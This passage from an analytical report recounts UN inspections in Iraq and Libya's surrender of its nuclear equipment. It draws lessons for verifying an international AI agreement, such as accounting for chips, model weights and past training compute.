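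Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only activities that the IAEA had been inspecting before the war. The omissions were deliberate. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, oversaw the nuclear weapons program and told the scientist drafting the declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, quotes the order. The leadership expected a short round of inspections that would find nothing to contradict the declaration. UNSCOM also thought the inspections might take only 90 days.

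Within weeks the inspectors had found tonnes of undeclared nuclear material and evidence of hidden enrichment programs. One program used electromagnetic separation, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. Another used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall. Kelley is almost certain that the Action Team would not have found these programs' facilities without help. Satellite images and American specialists led it to the electromagnetic equipment, and the centrifuge inspectors arrived with the serial numbers of machines that foreign firms had delivered to Iraq.

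In September 1991 a mostly American team of inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn. Iraqi officials would not let them keep the papers they found in the first. At the second, the inspectors refused to hand over what they had found, and Iraq held them in the car park for several days. The papers they obtained included two progress reports that explicitly described the weapons program, which inspectors used to guide their work for years.

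Iraq tended to admit what inspectors could already show and to hide the rest. At its Rashdiya centrifuge laboratory, staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil outside and rebuilt the interior so that it held no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

Kelley estimates that the nuclear inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 1995 took about 3,000 person-days in the field, not counting the work of UNSCOM's large support staff. In South Africa, inspectors needed about 30 person-days for the weapons and several hundred for the uranium.

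Inspectors in Iraq spent some of their effort chasing rumours. A dam expert examined a construction site near Mosul that was supposedly a cover for nuclear work, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling pipes of an alleged underground reactor. Neither found anything. Informants also claimed that Iraq had buried home-produced HEU in graveyards, without saying which ones. The claim made little technical sense, because Iraq had never mastered producing HEU and inspectors had accounted for all the HEU it had imported. Digging up graveyards would also have caused an uproar. But opponents of the inspections then cited the tip as proof that inspectors had not pursued every lead. Rumours are easy to start, so an inspectorate that promised to resolve all of them could never finish.

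### Destruction without witnesses

In 1991 Saddam ordered his officials to secretly destroy banned weapons that Iraq had not declared. The aim was to make Iraq's false declaration true after the fact by leaving it with no such weapons. According to a 2004 CIA retrospective quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Iraq got rid of most of the undeclared items, along with the records that could have confirmed their destruction.

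The plan left a gap in the accounts. For any type of weapon:

made or imported = used + destroyed in front of inspectors + destroyed in secret + still hidden

Inspectors could estimate the left side from purchase and production records, and could often estimate the first two terms on the right. Subtracting these gave them the total of the last two, but they could not work out how much of it Iraq had destroyed and how much it still had. In a recorded meeting in November 1995, the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told Saddam that Iraq had been proved to have produced 200 biological bombs and now had to prove it had destroyed them.

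Fragments, witnesses and surviving papers could supply some of the missing proof, but Iraq had reasons to withhold papers even when they supported its case. It hid records of how it had used and destroyed its Scud missile propellant because they would also have shown that it had made its own oxidizer, one of the propellant's ingredients, before 1991 and had lied about it.

Like Iraq, South Africa had no witnesses when it melted down its bombs, but it kept the uranium, so inspectors could weigh it and compare the result with the accounts of two organisations. Iraq had no comparable material from its chemical and biological weapons for them to weigh.

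The inspectors also destroyed evidence too early. They feared that their mandate might soon end, so they broke up centrifuge parts and blew up buildings before studying them properly. As a result, they lost the chance to trace how Iraq's centrifuge designs had developed. When they later asked about one of the buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was, since they had blown it up.

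A state that erased its model weights and scrapped its chips before inspectors arrived would create the same problem for itself. Suppliers' records might show how many chips it had bought, but inspectors could not tell whether those chips had been destroyed or hidden unless someone had kept the remains and could match them to serial numbers.

### Kamel's defection and the end of inspections

By the spring of 1995 Saddam's advisers were debating how much more to admit. Aziz wanted to acknowledge the biological program so that France and Russia, which favoured easing sanctions, could argue Iraq's case. Kamel advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq admitted to the program but denied having weaponised anything.

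On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence about the biological warheads, a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb before the 1991 war, and a procurement network in Europe. A week later the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with the inspectors, listed what Kamel knew and whether Iraq had declared it. Officials packed documents, microfiches and videotapes into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and had a security officer hint to the inspectors that they should look there. The government could then hand over its secrets while blaming Kamel for hiding them.

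The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq's disclosure at the chicken farm had been a real attempt to come clean, and that Iraq had stopped major concealment in 1995. But at the time of the disclosure, Western analysts saw a state that had deceived inspectors for four years and confessed only when caught.

That reading was mistaken about Iraq's intentions, but it was not foolish. In the earlier odds calculation, the boxes lowered the detection probability that an observer could reasonably assign to the inspections. Iraq had become more honest, but if four years of searching had missed the biological warheads, all the earlier searches that had found nothing were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

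The nuclear inspectors, meanwhile, made about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998. Most were at factories with no nuclear function, where the inspectors recorded the serial numbers of machine tools and returned to check that nobody had used them for nuclear work. According to Kelley, the relationship between the Action Team and the Iraqi directorate became almost too comfortable, since neither would have existed without the other.

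UNSCOM's relations with Iraq got worse. UNSCOM responded to Kamel's disclosures by investigating how Iraq had hidden things, which led it to military sites, palaces and the services that protected Saddam. Some of its missile inspectors also used their visits to plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate. Iraq was intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes, and by early 1998 it knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. Kelley believes that the spying damaged UNSCOM's reputation beyond repair. The spying also gave Iraq a reason to refuse access even if it had nothing to hide, and outsiders could not tell such a refusal from an attempt at concealment. A government asked to open its data centres would have a similar reason to refuse if it had grounds to think that some inspectors were working for a rival.

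Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998 and relented briefly in November under the threat of attack. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes. The dates in *Sanctions with Inspectors* indicate that Saddam refused to have them back after they had left, although Kelley describes Iraq as expelling them because of the bombing. For almost four years the inspectors watched Iraq from outside, using satellite images and published information.

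### The nuclear file and the others

The nuclear question was close to settled when the inspectors left in December 1998. In its 2003 work programme, the IAEA stated that no nuclear disarmament issues had remained unresolved at that time. The IAEA (2003) reported in April that it had found no indication that Iraq had ever succeeded in producing nuclear weapons, although Iraq had made significant progress before April 1991.

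Inspectors did not find everything. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge research, kept drawings and key centrifuge parts buried in his Baghdad garden throughout the inspections and gave them to the Americans after the invasion. They would have saved time for anyone who wanted to restart the program, though they did not amount to a program themselves. The equivalent for an AI program would be a copy of the code and weights on a few drives, which would be even easier to hide.

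UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of large quantities of weapons and dismantled the main chemical and biological facilities. But according to the Arms Control Association, it had much more trouble than the IAEA accounting for Iraq's past work, and it left many open questions to its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC).

Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, gave the Security Council two examples in January 2003. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000, which left 6,500 unexplained. Iraq also said that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in the summer of 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction.

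More than a hundred of the 173 pages in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document dated 6 March, deal with open questions. Blix had grouped these into 29 clusters, each ending with questions for Iraq, according to UN News' *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament* (2003). Many of the questions were old, as UNMOVIC had drawn on UNSCOM's reports, a 1999 review for the Security Council and Iraq's own declarations, according to an UNMOVIC explanation reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

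The list recorded items that Iraq had not accounted for, whether or not they still existed. Blix told the council on 7 March that UNMOVIC needed credible accounts of the missing items, or the items themselves "if they exist". UNMOVIC could not tell whether a missing bomb was in a warehouse or had been dropped on Iran in 1986. Iraqi officials misunderstood why inspectors were asking about these items. After the war, captured scientists were surprised when a former American inspector tried to resolve the old quantities with them, because they had assumed that the questions were a pretext.

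Iraq's nuclear program was easier to account for than its chemical and biological weapons. Enrichment needs distinctive equipment, foreign suppliers knew how much highly enriched uranium they had sold to Iraq, and river samples helped to show that Iraq was not secretly making plutonium. But armies fire chemical shells in battle without keeping careful count, and a laboratory can regrow a biological agent from a small culture. Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered almost 5,000 more chemical munitions. These were left over from the 1980s and did not belong to an active program, but they suggest that the Iraqi government probably could not have met a demand to account for every shell.

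### The aluminium tubes

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. On 7 December Iraq submitted a new declaration of more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC's experts found little significant new information about banned weapons in it (United Nations, 2003). In the first 60 days, the IAEA carried out 139 inspections at some 106 locations. These inspections concentrated on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes (UN News, 2003).

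The United States had argued that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin the uranium gas, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Purchasing records could settle the matter where the tubes alone could not, because a buyer has to tell suppliers exactly what he wants. Inspectors asked for the records of the Baghdad trading company that had sought the tubes, and it showed them every request it had issued and every offer it had received. The specifications matched the casing of an Italian rocket and were unsuitable for centrifuges. The tubes were also cheap, contrary to what the United States had claimed.

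The inspectors then searched other trading companies for several days. A French-led team made two exact copies of each computer's hard drive. An algorithm turned each drive's contents into a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. The team took one copy and left the other under seal with the Iraqis, so that either side could later show whether someone had tampered with the data. The same method would also work for data centre logs. However, it can reveal only changes made after copying, and cannot show that the records were true when first written.

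Kelley reports that the searches found many of the purchases the press had called suspicious, and that none was for nuclear use. Magnets that might have held centrifuge rotors in place were for loudspeakers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. According to the United Nations, he added that nothing indicated Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990 or to import aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Some of the purchases had still broken UN sanctions, even though they were not for nuclear use.

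The IAEA ended its inspections on 17 March, and the invasion began days later. Clearing up the tubes had removed one reason for suspicion, but it left the questions about chemical and biological weapons open. It may not have affected the decision to invade. *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites President George W. Bush telling senators in March 2002, eight months before inspectors returned, that he was going to take Saddam out. That July, his national security adviser told a senior diplomat that the president had already made up his mind.

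### Explaining the failure

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to stay if they kept denying, but disclosing more would also make the lifting of sanctions less likely because it would prove that Iraq had lied. This closely fits the events of 1995, when Iraq made its largest disclosures and came under more suspicion as a result. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

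Braut-Hegghammer also points to principal-agent problems, which arise when subordinates do not reliably do what their leaders want. Officials feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. In May 1995 Kamel told Saddam that nobody knew about some of the teams working on nuclear matters, and after Kamel defected even the highest officials were unsure what he could reveal. A government cannot declare what its staff have hidden from it. A government that ordered its laboratories to erase every copy of a model might likewise be unable to vouch that they had done so. *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much and the United States, which never made clear that compliance would end the punishment, too little.

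Saddam's fear for his own safety explains why Iraq obstructed UNSCOM. The organisations that guarded him also helped to hide weapons documents, so UNSCOM could not investigate the hiding without learning how he was protected. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had backed a coup plot that his security services broke up in 1996, and in October 1998 the US Congress made his removal official policy. The best evidence for this explanation is that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the same years in which it worked smoothly with the nuclear inspectors, who mostly visited factories. If Iraq had objected to all inspections, we would expect it to have obstructed both. But fear for Saddam's safety does not explain the false declaration of 1991, which came before UNSCOM began to probe his security services.

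Many writers after the war favoured the theory of "deterrence by doubt", that Saddam kept his disarmament ambiguous so that Iran and potential rebels at home would still fear him. The theory may explain some of his reluctance to readmit inspectors between 1998 and 2002, but little else. He did tell an FBI interviewer in June 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. But he said this as a prisoner, after the event, and wanting to hide weakness is not the same as pretending to have chemical weapons. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for the theory in the captured records. In a recording from 1998, Saddam says he fears his own comrades may suspect him of keeping hidden weapons, and assures them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq also told the world repeatedly that it had no such weapons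 and readmitted inspectors in 2002, both of which would have undermined a bluff.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, two political scientists, shift attention from Iraq to the United States. In their model a weaker state can secretly invest in weapons that will change the balance of power only after a delay. During that delay a stronger state has a chance to attack, and it may do so without clear evidence that the weapons program exists. In simplified form, war looks worthwhile to the stronger state when:

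probability of a hidden program × harm that war would prevent > cost of war

If leaders think the harm from another state's weapons program would be twenty times their losses from a war, a suspicion of just over 5% is enough to make war seem worthwhile. Mistaken wars become more likely when leaders expect war to be effective and their losses to be small, and when the other side's program is hard to observe. An honest state could therefore greatly reduce suspicion by cooperating and still be attacked.

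The model fits the American expectation of a quick, cheap victory. Its weakness is that the officials who chose war do not seem to have been uncertain. Most were convinced that Iraq had banned weapons, and the model doesn't explain why the inspections did so little to weaken that conviction or why these officials misjudged the war's cost so badly. Bush also said privately in March 2003 that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left, which suggests that he wanted more than to stop a suspected weapons program.

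Kelley says Iraq cooperated fully in 2002–03 but Washington did not want to believe it. As deputy leader of the nuclear inspections, he has first-hand knowledge but also a reputation to defend. The opening of the trading companies supports his account. So does the Iraq Survey Group, the American search after the invasion, which he says confirmed virtually all of the Action Team's findings. He also recalls American pressure to say publicly that issues remained unsettled, and a new team of American analysts who revived suspicions that inspectors had resolved ten years earlier.

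Blix's account is less favourable to Iraq. He told the Security Council that searches, some with ground-penetrating radar, had so far found no underground chemical or biological sites (transcript in CNN, 2003). He also said that Iraq had become more active in proposing steps that might help resolve the open issues, but he was disappointed that a country with such a developed bureaucracy had produced so few new documents. Kelley and Blix may both be right, because they were investigating different weapons. Iraq could open a trading company's records to the nuclear inspectors, but it could not produce records of its chemical and biological stocks if it had destroyed those records in 1991.

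The explanations apply to different years. In 1991 Iraq lied and destroyed weapons in secret, which left it without evidence it later needed. After 1995, Saddam had little reason to work with UNSCOM because sanctions might never be lifted and he feared for his safety. By 2002 Iraq had strong reasons to cooperate, and it persuaded the inspectors on the nuclear question. It still failed to persuade the United States, which by then wanted a change of government as well as disarmament, and no inspection result could have satisfied that demand.

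### Uranium in Mosul

Iraq returned to ordinary IAEA safeguards after the war. In July 2014, a month after the Islamic State group captured Mosul, the Iraqi government told the UN secretary-general that some kilograms of uranium compounds were in the city. Kelley says that Iraq had never declared them and that the IAEA's safeguards department apparently did not know about them in 2012, by which time the agency had drawn its broader conclusion for Iraq. His dates are uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper he says that as late as 2018 Iraq had received only the weaker finding that it had not diverted declared material.

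A few kilograms of uranium compounds had escaped twelve years of UN-mandated monitoring, including some of the most intrusive inspections ever carried out. They do not amount to a weapons program, but the broader conclusion is supposed to cover all of a state's nuclear material.

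## What did Libya's surrender of its nuclear equipment prove?

Iraq destroyed banned weapons in secret and could not prove afterwards that it had. Libya instead handed over its nuclear equipment intact, and American aircraft flew it to Tennessee, where inspectors could count and test it. Nobody could doubt that this equipment had left the country, but it was harder to establish whether Libya had kept anything back. It later emerged that Libya had kept some of its chemical weapons.

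### A program in boxes

Libya belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but secretly worked towards nuclear weapons from the mid-1980s until 2003. Muammar Gaddafi's government could make very little of what it needed, so it bought from abroad, mainly from A. Q. Khan's network. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and parts for another 200 in 1997. Libya had one of them working by October 2000 and began linking others into cascades, but it had not completed a cascade when it moved the equipment for security reasons in 2002. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced model and received parts in bulk, but none of the rotating ones. It had about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride to feed into centrifuges, and said it had never used any of it.

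The IAEA's ElBaradei visited Tripoli and called Libya's nuclear effort a "programme in boxes". Egypt's former representative to the agency recalls the remark in Al Majalla's *Why Libya isn't the right model for Iran's nuclear climbdown*.

In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's envoys told the British and American governments that he was willing to dismantle his weapons programs. Libya kept buying equipment during the talks, according to the *Libya Nuclear Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. In October the two governments intercepted a German ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. American officials then gave the Libyans photographs of the parts and a recording of a telephone call between Khan and the head of the Libyan program. Within weeks American and British experts were visiting secret sites, and on 19 December Libya announced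 that it would give up all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs.

### What left and what stayed

The weapon design documents left Libya on 22 January 2004. Four days later, transport planes carried about 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) of documents and equipment from the nuclear and missile programs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. NTI reports that the cargo included containers of uranium hexafluoride, two of the advanced centrifuges and parts for more. In March, more than 1,000 other centrifuge and missile parts followed, and a Russian company flew out 16 kg of highly enriched uranium fuel from Libya's research reactor.

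Libya could no longer enrich uranium. It could not easily replace the centrifuges, because it had never managed to build its own and governments now knew about the network that had sold them. It kept 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, which can't be enriched in a centrifuge until a conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya needed several months to rearrange the drums of concentrate so that inspectors could count them. The inspectors found 6,367 drums, the same number Libya had declared.

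Removal also preserved evidence, unlike the demolitions in Iraq. The IAEA examined the equipment in the United States to check whether Libya's declaration was complete, and questioned the middlemen about what they had shipped. It could also investigate why some of Libya's centrifuge equipment carried particles of enriched uranium, which Libya said had come with the equipment from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan sent the agency some centrifuge components for comparison, and the analysis supported Libya's explanation.

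The former Egyptian envoy complains that the United States and Britain excluded the IAEA from the dismantling. The two governments did lead the work, but NTI says that IAEA inspectors tagged and sealed most of the equipment and helped to evaluate it. Without the inspectors, other governments would have had to rely on Washington's account of what was in the crates.

### What removal could not show

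Western intelligence did not know that Libya had drawings of a nuclear weapon until Libya revealed them. Khan's network had supplied them in late 2001 or early 2002, and Libya said it had done nothing with them. Kelley, one of the two inspectors who examined the drawings, writes that nobody can say whether they were the only copies.

Any search for copies would have had to include electronic files. Libya gave the IAEA its centrifuge drawings on electronic media, and the agency later found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. The Los Angeles Times (2008) pointed out that such files could be sent by e-mail or carried on a memory stick. The same is true of anything digital, including model weights. Investigators also found that people in the network had documents on casting and machining HEU, so Libya might have been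 able to get another set even if it had surrendered every page.

Libya's declaration was also incomplete. In December 2003 Libya gave the IAEA a timeline that placed the program's decisive turn in 1995. Early in 2007 members of Khan's network told the agency that their contacts with Libya were older. Libya then acknowledged that a senior official had met Khan in January 1984 and that further meetings between 1989 and 1991 had led to a deal. The timeline had also left out microfiches with designs for four nuclear facilities, including a pilot plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA did not see these until December 2006. The designs lacked the most sensitive parts, and gaps in the numbering of the two storage boxes suggested that other boxes might be missing. Libya said it had shown the agency everything it had received.

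Inspectors tracked down some of the engineers who had drawn these designs in 1986. Their employer had told them that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. The agency found no sign of the facilities in Libya.

The IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" when the account has no internal contradictions and fits everything the agency knows. It calls an account "not inconsistent" when the agency has too little information to confirm it but no credible information against it. The IAEA used only the weaker phrase for Libya's claim that it had never acted on the weapon drawings and for Libya's account of its nuclear program as a whole.

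### Two inspectors and about 20 sites

Kelley and a French colleague carried out the weapons inspection in about 30 person-days and visited about 20 sites. They had one day with the drawings before these went to the United States and Britain. They used the drawings to work out which machines and explosives Libya would have needed to build the device, then looked for these in universities, missile factories and explosives plants.

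The weapons work in South Africa took about as long, but inspectors there had logbooks and accounts to check, while in Libya there were few documents. No IAEA member state briefed the two men on the Libyan program. They chose the sites jointly with the Libyan agency that had run the program, and travelled in government cars with government drivers, so a surprise visit was practically impossible.

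According to Kelley, everything Libya declared was within about 100 km of Tripoli. He must mean sites linked to weapons or enrichment, because the ore concentrate was at Sabha, far to the south. The inspectors noticed the pattern but had no outside information about where else to look. They heard rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the remote south-east, but did not consider them a serious concern.

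Libya never supplied the political documents the inspectors asked for and was reluctant to share financial ones. Kelley thinks officials were mostly hiding evidence of corruption, which is plausible. But government orders could have shown how far the leadership had told its scientists to go, which the phrase "not inconsistent" left unclear.

At the missile factories the inspectors found vacuum induction furnaces, which can melt uranium in the quantities a weapon needs, though nobody had used them for that. The IAEA briefly put the factories on its list for continued inspection, then dropped them because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley thinks the agency gave up its right to inspect them and got nothing in return. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya's capabilities were not suited to making weapon components, so the immediate danger was small. Still, routine inspections would no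 longer reveal a change in how Libya used the furnaces.

### Volunteering a secret

Libya gained credibility by producing the weapon drawings because it might well have kept them secret. The odds calculation from the first section shows why this counts for more than admitting what the other side already knows. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of cheating by:

(probability that a cheating state would provide it) / (probability that an honest state would provide it)

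When American officials confronted the Libyans with centrifuge parts from the seized ship, a cheating government would have admitted to buying them almost as readily as an honest one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheating government would admit it with a probability of 95% and an honest one with a probability of 100%. A skeptic who began 90% sure that Libya was cheating would still be about 90% sure after the admission. Now suppose that an honest government would volunteer bomb drawings the Americans didn't know about with a probability of 80%, and a cheating one with a probability of 20%. That disclosure would lower the skeptic's estimate from 90% to 69%. Volunteering a secret is stronger evidence of honesty than admitting a known purchase whenever a cheating government would rather have kept the secret.

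Libya's disclosure is somewhat weaker evidence of honesty than it appears. By December, Libya knew that Western intelligence had listened to Khan's telephone calls, so it could not be sure that the drawings were still secret. A government in that position may volunteer things because it fears the other side will find them anyway. For the same reason, an inspectorate benefits from not revealing how much it knows.

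The boxes of documents on Hussein Kamel's chicken farm had the opposite effect for Iraq, largely because they appeared after four years of false declarations. Libya showed its drawings before the weapons inspection started, so they did not contradict anything it had told those inspectors.

### The chemical weapons that Libya kept

A state can also reveal one secret in order to look honest about another. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004 and seemed unusually open. Officials showed Western experts more than 2,800 empty chemical bombs at a desert ranch that intelligence services had not known about, and later disclosed another 742. They said they had admitted to only 1,500 the previous October because they had not yet believed that Gaddafi would go through with disarmament.

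On 1 November 2011, after rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi, Libya's new authorities told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that they had found more chemical weapons (OPCW, 2011). Inspectors went to Libya in January 2012 and confirmed that there was a hidden stockpile. They verified undeclared sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, and judged that munitions, mainly artillery shells, were also chemical weapons (OPCW, 2012).

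Accounts differ on whether the shells were full. An OPCW spokesman said they were not, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. But *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes several hundred munitions loaded with mustard. The OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014) supports this, reporting that Libya had by then destroyed the mustard in its artillery projectiles and aerial bombs. Libya had declared only empty bombs and crushed them all in 2004, so the filled munitions presumably came from the hidden stock.

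IDSA gives 24.7 tonnes of sulfur mustard in the original declaration and 26.3 tonnes after the discovery, so Libya had concealed only about 6% of the total. American intelligence had made a much larger error, estimating 100 tonnes before Libya's disclosures.

OPCW inspectors had been in Libya regularly since 2004 but had missed the two undeclared sites. They were there to watch Libya destroy what it had declared, and the treaty's routine inspections cover only places that a state has listed. Inspectors could have looked elsewhere only if a treaty member had demanded a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. According to IDSA, no member had ever demanded one.

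The government that hid this mustard also vouched for the nuclear declaration, so the discovery makes that declaration somewhat less credible. But Libya's new rulers had no reason to protect Gaddafi's secrets, and NTI records no comparable nuclear find. It does mention about 6,400 barrels of uranium ore concentrate at a former military site, but inspectors had counted almost the same number of drums in 2004. Libya was in civil conflict, though, and so was poorly placed to search its own archives.

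### Relief and cooperation

The UN Security Council had voted to end its sanctions in 2003, after Libya accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions remained. Between January and September 2004, joint American and British teams first took away the most dangerous items, then removed or destroyed the rest, and finally questioned officials to learn how far the programs had gone. After each stage, the United States lifted some restrictions and improved diplomatic relations. On 23 April, President Bush ended most of the remaining limits on doing business with Libya, which let American oil companies return, but he kept the country on the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

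The order suited removing equipment better than checking the declaration, because Libya received its largest economic reward months before the questioning ended. Any agreement with staged rewards, including one on AI, would carry the same risk.

After 2004 Libya answered the IAEA's questions but seems to have volunteered little. Kelley says that Libyan cooperation stopped quickly once sanctions were lifted and oil sales resumed. But the IAEA, which had several more years of dealings with Libya to draw on, reported in 2008 that Libya had given prompt and unrestricted access beyond its legal duties, allowed visits to military institutes after September 2004, and provided detailed information about payments to Khan's network. This evidence contradicts any claim that cooperation ended altogether. However, Libya made its later disclosures about Khan and the microfiches only after outsiders had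 talked to the agency.

Libya's chemical disarmament also slowed. In 2007 Libya pulled out of a contract under which the United States would have paid most of the cost of an incinerator for its mustard agent. When Libya's own destruction plant broke down in February 2011, seven years after the country joined the treaty, 45% of the declared mustard agent had still not been destroyed.

Libyan officials had complaints too. Braut-Hegghammer's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, published by the Wilson Center, reports that many officials interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. They had expected a broader economic recovery than they got, and had sought a guarantee of the regime's security without receiving one. American negotiators had refused to promise specific rewards in advance, so each side could remember the understanding differently.

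### The "Libya model"

President Bush said that Libya had set a standard he hoped other nations would follow. The case had much to recommend it as verification, since inspectors and foreign experts removed the centrifuges, the uranium hexafluoride and the drawings from the country within months and without a war.

Then in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and other governments drew a different lesson. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, collects their statements. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for incentives, which Khamenei compared to "giving a child candy or chocolate". In 2016 North Korea's state news agency cited Iraq and Libya as regimes that were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs.

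One reply is that Gaddafi gave up very little. Braut-Hegghammer describes the Libyan program as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, mainly because the state was too weak to run them. If she is right, Gaddafi would probably have had no bomb to protect him in 2011 even if he had kept every centrifuge. That would also make Libya a poor model for persuading a state with a working arsenal to disarm, since such a state would be giving up far more.

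However, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the program told her that Libya was five years from a nuclear weapon when it stopped. She finds the estimate unrealistic, but they may have believed it. If they did, the leadership thought it was making a large sacrifice, which is better evidence of a real change of policy than surrendering something it knew to be worthless. It would also explain the bitterness afterwards.

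It is hard to say how much Gaddafi's fate changed what other governments did. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, five years before he fell, and both it and Iran had reason to cite an example that justified their existing policies. Libyan regret also began well before 2011. Saif al-Islam said one of his father's main worries in 2003 was that Western powers would find it easier to support an uprising against him if he had no nuclear program. After they did support one, every other government with the same worry could cite Libya. Inspectors could not have prevented this, because they had done their work and the threat came from members of the coalition.

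The argument came up again in 2025, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, demanded a "Libya-style deal" with Iran. Kamal Kharrazi, who heads an Iranian foreign policy council, called the Libya model a joke and said that Iran's nuclear knowledge was irreversible. The former Egyptian envoy makes a similar point in Al Majalla, that Libya had imported its program while Iran had built much of its own over decades. Removing Libya's equipment persuaded people because Libya could not make replacements. Most states also import their advanced AI chips, so shipping the chips out would be hard to reverse as long as suppliers refused to send more. A state that made its own chips would prove much less by giving them all up, because it could make more.

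## Can past AI computing be accounted for as uranium was?

A state that ships its AI chips abroad can show that it no longer has them, but the coalition would still want to know what they had computed before they left. If the state had secretly finished a frontier training run in its last year with the chips, it could keep the resulting model on a few drives and run it later on rented chips. Inspectors in South Africa, who had a similar worry about hidden bombs, compared the uranium that went into the enrichment plant with the uranium that came out. An inspectorate could try the same with computing by working out how much the state's chips could have done and checking how much of that the records account for.

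### Listing the chips

The inspectorate would begin with a list of every AI chip the program has used, including each chip's model and the dates it started and stopped work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains why chips are a better starting point than the program's other inputs. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many uses besides AI. High-end AI chips are more specialised, and enough of them to matter would take up a lot of room.

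Manufacturers' sales records could supply most of the list, with a serial number, buyer and shipping date for each chip. Inspectors could compare them with customs entries and the state's own purchase orders. These comparisons are useful because different organisations keep the records, as the AEC and Armscor did for South Africa's uranium. They are less useful if the chip maker is in the state under inspection, because the maker and the state could collude. Inspectors would then want records from the maker's suppliers. Epoch AI already estimates how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the leading chip designers consume.

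The list then has to add up:

chips bought or made = chips present + chips sold or exported + chips scrapped + chips missing

Purchase records don't cover rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A national program could also rent chips in another country, so the inspectorate would need cloud contracts and invoices as well as purchase records.

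Budgets offer a rough check on past computing. A training run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest one with a published estimate, would take about 720 million hours on H100 chips working at 35% of their peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in a cost estimate, the run would cost about $1.4 billion, which is hard to hide in a set of accounts. But a state that already owned the chips would have paid for them earlier, and a secret run would add little to its spending beyond electricity and salaries.

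Electricity bills are also hard to interpret, because newer chips do more computing with the same power. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch converts such figures into chips, using Nvidia's specifications and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch estimates that one gigawatt ran roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025. An inspector who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 bill would miss more than two-fifths of the computing.

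### Counting chips on site

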